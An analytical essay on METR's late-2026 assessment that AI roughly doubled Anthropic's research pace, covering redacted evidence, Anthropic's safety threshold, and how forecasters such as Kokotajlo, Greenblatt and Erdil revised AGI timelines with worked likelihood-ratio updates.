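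AI progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of task that developers were targeting. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, which are the easiest areas to train for because developers can check answers automatically. Its fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, did not accelerate. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. However, Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

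Tuning to benchmarks could explain a steeper trend at Anthropic only if the company had done more of it since October 2025 than before. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are Anthropic's own, so their answers are less likely to have leaked into the training data from the internet, but they are also convenient for researchers to tune to. METR adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly *saturated*, meaning that models score close to the maximum. Once models get nearly every answer right, the measured gap between two models depends on the few remaining questions, and small errors in the assumed difficulty of those questions matter more.

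The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's assessment of public models from later in November, concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

OpenAI's November post on research acceleration includes an index that would help with some of these doubts. Its points can't be converted into Anthropic's, but analysts could still compare the timing of any change. If OpenAI's trend also steepened in late 2025, a shared cause, such as better coding agents or a training method both companies adopted, would be a more likely explanation than Anthropic's slow stretch and the jump to Mythos.

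### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has always trained each generation of models with more compute than the last, and the old trend already includes the benefit, so compute could have made the trend steeper only by growing faster than before. METR had the company's figures for compute at each stage of training, so it could check this more directly than any outsider.

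This leaves dprkay to explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7. A larger training run seems a likely cause. If Mythos Preview was on the usual trend for training compute, Opus 4.7 may have been well below it. That could explain a jump between the two model families without any change in how fast Anthropic's training compute was growing.

METR's conclusion also doesn't cover the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli estimated that AI explains less than half of the acceleration after accounting for faster growth in that computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safe, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

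Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. Suppose Anthropic buys more chips for experiments because AI helps its researchers make use of them. AI caused the purchase, but part of the resulting progress comes from the chips. That progress still counts toward the feedback loop behind many short timelines, as long as the company has the money and suppliers to keep buying chips.

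Hiring could also explain the steeper trend. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay counts two mentions of hiring among the eleven researchers METR quotes. As with training compute, hiring would make the trend steeper only if the staff were growing faster than before or getting better. Another researcher favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was. According to Brinsa, the staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

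METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would be making it about 1.8 times as fast. Across METR's range for the overall speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, AI would account for a speedup of about 1.24 to 2.6 times. Any of these would require researchers themselves to have sped up by considerably more.

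Other factors plausibly mattered in late 2025, because AI could hardly have caused most of a doubling that began in October. In November 2025, the typical heavy user at Anthropic thought Opus 4.5 had doubled their productivity. Even if that was right and applied to the whole staff, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. The effect would also have taken time to show up in finished models, and dprkay guesses that this delay is three to six months for discoveries about pretraining.

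But if something else started the acceleration and AI later took over, the other causes must have faded at about the same time as AI's help grew. Otherwise, progress would have become much more than twice as fast. That timing is possible, since a one-time change such as a larger model raises scores once and then stops adding to the trend, but it is a slightly suspicious coincidence. dprkay prefers an account that avoids the coincidence, in which progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently. AI's contribution could then grow without the other causes fading. The error bars are too wide to show whether progress sped up once or has kept speeding up.

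METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. The 80% therefore refers mostly to people working faster with AI, and few people have seen the evidence needed to check that figure.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it had seen but could not describe. The table includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause.

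The estimates of algorithmic progress may be the most important missing data. They would measure the software progress multiplier much more directly than an index of finished models can, and would not depend on assumptions about how hard benchmark questions are. Without them, readers can test, at least roughly, the claim that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but they have almost no way to test the 80% figure.

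According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish granted that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets that could help other developers speed up. The concern is reasonable, but METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. METR may well believe this, since its conclusion is firmer than an index with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 could support. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it all. McCandlish, who had access to all of it, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it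 was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. The redacted evidence probably makes it close to certain that AI is causing some acceleration, but doesn't establish how much.

METR's independence matters more when nobody can check its work. It depends on AI companies for access, and it disclosed that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. That would give it a reason to be lenient with Anthropic. In this case, though, it is not obvious whether Anthropic would have preferred a high figure, which supports its public warnings about the pace of AI but also brings it closer to its own safety threshold.

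### Anthropic's threshold and its changing estimates

Anthropic's safety policy treats "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as an early warning. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

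The company's statements about how close it was changed quickly over 2026:

| When | Where | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| April | Announcement of Mythos Preview's test results | Doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing |
| August | Public risk report | Research was significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2, and plausibly above it |
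| Late September | System card for Opus 5.5 | A speedup of at least 1.5 |
| By early November | System card for a Haiku model | A speedup of about 1.7 |
| Early November | Filing for its stock-market listing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |

In seven months, Anthropic went from needing ten times as much uplift for a doubling to having almost enough. AI had become more useful, but probably not ten times more. Staff estimated a fourfold gain in output in the spring, and their Slack polls in October averaged a twelvefold speedup. Even if both figures are accurate and measure the same thing, uplift had only tripled. Anthropic's April estimate of the uplift needed for a doubling was therefore probably much too high, as Greenblatt had argued at the time.

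The public and private versions of the August report are harder to reconcile. In the public version, Anthropic said it did not yet think its research was twice as fast, though Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) also noted the company's growing uncertainty about the risks. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR also used the private figures to convert one of Anthropic's leading indicators into an acceleration of 1.97. Measurements of this kind cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

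In its review of the August report, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. It complained that the report's description made strong evidence sound weaker. This was a better result for Anthropic than in May, when METR (2026) considered the evidence in the February report weak and wrote that, taken alone, it would probably have led METR to disagree with the report's conclusion.

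Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's central figures support this, since progress about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for most of the speedup, would seem to satisfy both conditions. The policy requires only that AI's role be plausible.

However, the policy compares current progress with Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to it, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year, a rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast, short of the 36 needed to meet the first condition. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the earlier rate it uses for comparison, which would reveal much less to competitors than the evidence it removed.

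## How far the measured speedup should move a timeline forecast

METR's assessment of Anthropic gave forecasters a number to check their predictions against. Its central estimates are that the pace of progress doubled and that about 80% of the increase was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI's help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. All comparable numbers published earlier were lower, including those from the forecasters with the shortest timelines.

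### Who was closer

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Value implied by METR's central estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Pace of AI progress with AI's help, end of 2026 | About 1.45 | About 1.7 |
| Greenblatt | The same, during 2026 | 1.15–1.3 | About 1.7 |
| Kokotajlo's model (August 2026) | Chance that this pace is at least 1.7 in November 2026 | Under 4% | About 1.7 |
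| Newman's slow scenario (January 2025) | Speedup of researchers' work, up to 2035 | 2 | About 3.7 |
| Kokotajlo (mid-2026) | Speedup of coding at the leading companies | 2 | No measurement |
| Greenblatt (2025) | Speedup of research engineering, early 2027 | About 2 | No measurement |

*AI 2027* came closest. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the real speedup is five months ahead of the scenario. A cruder conversion assumes that half of AI progress comes from software, so a speedup of 1.7 corresponds to a software progress multiplier of 2.4. The scenario's fictional company passes that multiplier in January 2027, which would make the lead two or three months. The lead is also recent, since one version of the group's calculation puts AI's contribution in May 2026 at only 1.2, below the scenario's figure of somewhere between 1.25 and 1.45 for that month.

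Two figures of 1.7 are easy to confuse, one for researcher uplift and one for the speedup of overall progress. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cited a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI gave research staff an uplift of 1.7. By his formula, that would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, in the middle of his range for the year. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would require a researcher uplift of about 3.7.

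METR's plausible range for AI's contribution runs from 1.24 to 2.6, so none of these misses is certain. The low end falls inside Greenblatt's range and requires a researcher uplift of about 1.75, which is possible even in Newman's slow scenario. The forecasters who did worst were the ones who thought AI hardly helped researchers.

The measured speedup rules out only the strictest versions of the view that a shortage of computing power will limit progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that more labour has already roughly doubled the pace without compute getting in the way, and that this rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. But the fairly tight bottleneck considered earlier, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, is still consistent with the measurement. Under that bottleneck, extra labour can never make software progress more than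 2.2 times as fast. An overall pace of 1.7 requires a software multiplier of 2.05, and researchers would have to work about 15 times as fast to produce it, which is not far from the 12 in Anthropic's Slack polls. At an overall pace of 1.8, they would have to work about 120 times as fast, which almost nobody would believe. The measurement is therefore just below the point where this view would fail. Davidson himself thinks the most plausible version of the bottleneck view was always that compute would become a problem somewhat later.

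Progress on the capability measures in *AI 2027* does not match the measured speedup. In February the AI Futures Project found that these measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later raised that figure to 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. At 75% of the predicted pace since April 2025, AI in November 2026 would be about as capable as the scenario predicted for June 2026, and its help would make progress at most 1.45 times as fast. The mismatch may be because AI of a given ability helps researchers more than the forecasters assumed, because capabilities caught up over the summer and autumn, or because METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their own model had been wrong but could not reach a strong conclusion.

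### What forecasters did next

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast furthest. In its November update, all the forecasters expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. With one, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028.

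Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030, and Halstead's was January 2029. The group says METR's assessment was the biggest of many influences on the change.

It reached the new dates in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
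|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much research help each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's records of how much research AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

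These methods are not independent, because several depend on METR's estimate and others use Anthropic's own account of how much AI helps. The February date deserves the least weight, because fewer than one in 25 runs of the group's most aggressive model had reached a speedup of 1.7 by November, and in most of those the speedup was growing very fast. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

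By August, before METR published its November assessment, Kokotajlo had already moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to November 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that by April he had cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI's task lengths from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to reduce the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Ordinary evidence about coding agents had therefore moved his forecast by about two years.

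Cotra called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. In her extrapolation, better AI speeds up researchers, who then build still better AI sooner, and superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. But she called this extrapolation naive and her estimate of a tenfold uplift very uncertain, and she noted that she had not seen the unredacted evidence.

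Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives similar dates with a lower probability. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed him, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's finding, but his argument rests mostly on progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

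Patel expects AI research to follow the same course, since AI is best at well-defined problems that reward persistence and knowledge of many fields. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was little evidence AI could ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel answers that this matters less to an AI company, which wants a training method that works and cares little about the theory. Patel also suggests that many discoveries already within reach may have been missed, citing the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. The argument would be much the same without METR's assessment, so Patel's change of mind is little evidence of how much a measured speedup should count.

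Greenblatt said in advance that if he believed in a researcher uplift of 4, his median forecast for an automated coder would be about 1.3 years away. METR's central figures imply an uplift of about 3.7, so if he accepted them, his median would now be around early 2028.

Mowshowitz updated only slightly because he had made his major updates earlier. He thought people inside the companies had been saying for some time, as loudly as they could, that progress was speeding up. He was surprised that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. Someone who already believed that AI had doubled the pace of progress should barely update on a measured speedup of 2x.

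### Why others hardly moved

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, still has a median of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he says he mainly disagrees with Kokotajlo about the *software-only singularity*, an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data, in which perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. METR measured the speed of progress while Anthropic continues to buy chips, so its result is only indirect evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply.

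The two men's forecasts are closer than their dates suggest. Patel summarises Erdil as giving around a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. One piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring Erdil to even odds. Both agreed that either man's probability is high enough to need a plan.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable doing so. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people are updating too quickly. He repeats his argument about experiment compute and also objects to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. The AI Futures Project's model treats that step as one more piece of AI research, so faster research brings it closer. Many people with long timelines think the step depends on something outside the lab,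 such as collecting data in other fields, and METR has no evidence about that.

This seems right about superintelligence, but it is a weaker reason to leave a forecast for automated AI research unchanged. Davidson updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, because AI was better at it and improving faster than he had realised. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards, because compute could still become a bottleneck and some improved algorithms may emerge only in larger training runs.

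Another reason not to move the forecast is that Anthropic's recent speedup may just be a later version of OpenAI's. nostalgebraist broke the public capabilities index down by company in a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread from 2024. The index's slope doubled in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, around the time reasoning training arrived. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. So each company has sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it originally did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

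The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before the acceleration that METR measured. The company may have needed that long to scale the method up. METR also saw evidence about the causes that isn't available to outsiders, and it accepts that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. But if AI caused only 30% of a doubling instead of 80%, it contributed a factor of 1.3, and Greenblatt's range would have been right.

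One commenter told Patel that they used AI all day in a real job and saw no such speedup. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. The claim is that AI research is one of the exceptions, and that progress there will later improve AI at the rest. If so, experience in other jobs is weak evidence against a speedup at Anthropic.

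### A worked update

Suppose someone starts at even odds between short and long timelines. They think a measured speedup of 1.7 or more in late 2026 had a 40% chance if timelines are short and a 10% chance if they are long. The likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.1 = 4, so seeing that result raises their probability of short timelines from 50% to 80%.

That assumes the measurement works. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that it is uninformative, perhaps because the index is distorted or because something other than AI caused the acceleration, and that an uninformative measurement gives a high reading half the time. The chance of a high reading is then:

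- with short timelines, 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43
- with long timelines, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22

The ratio falls from 4 to just under 2, and the result falls from 80% to 66%. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 18%.

The 10% figure suits someone whose long timeline rests on AI being of little use to researchers. Someone who instead expects AI to speed up research until chips run short might have given a reading of 1.7 a probability of, say, 35%, almost as high as a short-timeline forecaster would. With the same allowance for faulty measurement, the chance of a high reading on this view is 0.395. The likelihood ratio is then 0.43/0.395, or about 1.1, which raises the probability of a short timeline from 50% to 52%.

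Most people who are unsure have both kinds of long timeline in mind. If they start with 50% on short timelines and 25% on each long-timeline view, the reading raises short timelines to 58% and the compute-limited view to 27%, and lowers the view that AI is of little use to 15%. Much of the effect is therefore to make the compute-limited view more credible than the other long-timeline view.

The invented 40% also favors short timelines. The only published probability for this reading comes from the AI Futures Project, whose most aggressive model put it below 4%. Suppose the true chances were 4% with short timelines and 1% with long ones. The ratio for a perfect measurement would still be 4. But with a 30% chance of a faulty measurement, the chance of a high reading is 0.178 with short timelines and 0.157 with long ones, a ratio of 1.13, which moves even odds to only 53%. When a result is very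 unlikely under both short and long timelines, a faulty measurement becomes the most likely explanation. In this example, it would account for more than 80% of high readings even if timelines were short.

It is fair to object that the 4% came from a model its makers now think was wrong, and that a sensible person would have given a speedup of 1.7 a much higher chance, since Anthropic had already reported at least 1.5 in September. But the same objection also weakens any dates that come from that model after filtering.

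We can compare these numbers with Lifland's update. In August he gave a 10% chance to an automated coder by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, so his chance for one by the end of 2027 was probably around 20%. A superhuman researcher should not come before an automated coder, so its chance should have been no higher. By November he thought a superhuman researcher was more likely than not in 2027, which takes a likelihood ratio of at least 4. A ratio of 2 would have moved him from 20% to about 33%. He had other evidence too, but he seems to have treated METR's reading as close to a clean one.

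### Could automation merely sustain the present pace?

Cotra accepts that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new pace, because the easy ideas run out sooner. A sceptic of her extrapolation can therefore agree that AI is already very useful to researchers, and becoming more so every month, and still expect progress to remain about twice as fast, or to slow down.

A rough calculation shows that the objection is serious. In the earlier example, where software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort needed, researcher uplift has to double every two and a half months to keep that pace. With the most favourable of the central estimates for returns to research effort, it has to double about every five months. The figures from Anthropic's staff rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, a doubling every four and a half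 months, although the two polls asked different questions. So AI's help seems to be growing only slightly faster than it needs to under the most favourable estimate, and progress would soon slow under the earlier example's assumptions.

Lifland and colleagues extended the recent pace of progress in a straight line, with no extra help from automation, and still found that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Their model suggests that AI's judgement about research is already near that of a typical human researcher. If so, a steady pace closes the remaining gap quickly.

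But this works only for people who think the distance is short. If AGI was fourteen years away at the old pace, permanently doubling that pace brings it forward from 2040 to 2033. That is a large change, but AGI is still seven years away.

Davidson's analysis suggests another reply. He breaks the feedback loop into stages and finds that the biggest surprise was how much research labour a moderate rise in AI's abilities supplied. Lifland and colleagues infer that each extra point on the capabilities index has recently multiplied AI's help by more than the previous point did. If that continues, AI's help could grow faster than ideas get harder to find. But the inference depends on how fast the help grew. It implies that a superhuman researcher would arrive in December 2027 if staff's estimates of their own uplift are right, and in July if all the speedup came in the past year.

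According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This counts against the objection, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered this one.

### Readings that would still separate the views

The forecasts for late 2026 were so close together that a rough measurement could hardly distinguish them, but those for 2027 are much further apart.

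If AI's contribution rose from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November, and its excess over 1 keeps multiplying by the same factor every six months, AI will multiply the pace of progress by about 3.4 by May 2027 and 9.6 by November. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic has had the same one-time change as OpenAI, Anthropic's index should keep rising in a straight line, at roughly the rate of 29 points a year in METR's data. Even a measurement that could be off by a factor of 1.5 would usually distinguish 1.7 from 3.4, and would easily distinguish it from 9.6. But by then models may be so close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's benchmarks that the index no longer works well.

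The share of research that AI leads could be a useful check. Anthropic put it at 26% in August 2026. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. Sarma and colleagues had proposed revising the assumptions behind longer timelines once AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, or completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Both could happen in 2027 if the extrapolation holds. If the share stalled at 40%, that would suggest the remaining work is much harder to automate. Anthropic's figure would be much more convincing if an outside check confirmed it.

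A slowdown in the growth of computing power would test two of the sceptics' explanations. The AI Futures Project expects growth in training compute and in human staff to slow, but nobody in this debate has predicted how the index will respond on a particular date. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and experiment compute for most of the rest, a return to the earlier growth rate of experiment compute should eventually bring the pace down from 2 to below 1.5. If some algorithms depend on scale, as Davidson thinks possible, slower growth in training compute would also reduce the pace. A pace that stayed at 2 would count against both explanations. Outsiders could run this test only if companies published how much computing power they use for experiments and training, or at least how fast each is growing.

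METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so for AGI the most important thing to measure may be whether AI also speeds up work without clear answers. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and that improvements in learning methods tend to work in other areas too. For example, researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images.

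Data might be an exception, since experts in a field may have to supply it. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate it artificially, which needs no expertise in law or medicine. This is some evidence against Tadepalli's worry, but it covers only pretraining on public data. Expertise in those fields may matter more later, when companies train models for particular jobs.

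The biggest difference between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 is that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. An AI that wins at games would fit both predictions. How quickly it masters a game it has never seen might distinguish the two, because Kokotajlo expects AI to stop needing far more data than people soon after it automates research. Patel's example of something AI can't yet do is work as his video editor.

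If AI that beats experts at everything arrives in 2027, it will largely settle the dispute between short and long timelines. If it doesn't arrive, that will be weaker evidence for long timelines than many people would expect. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and so a 35–65% chance of not arriving. If Erdil gives it a 95% chance of not arriving, the likelihood ratio in favour of his view would be only about 1.5 to 2.7. A superhuman AI researcher is a better test for 2027, because all of the Project's forecasters expect one by the end of that year.
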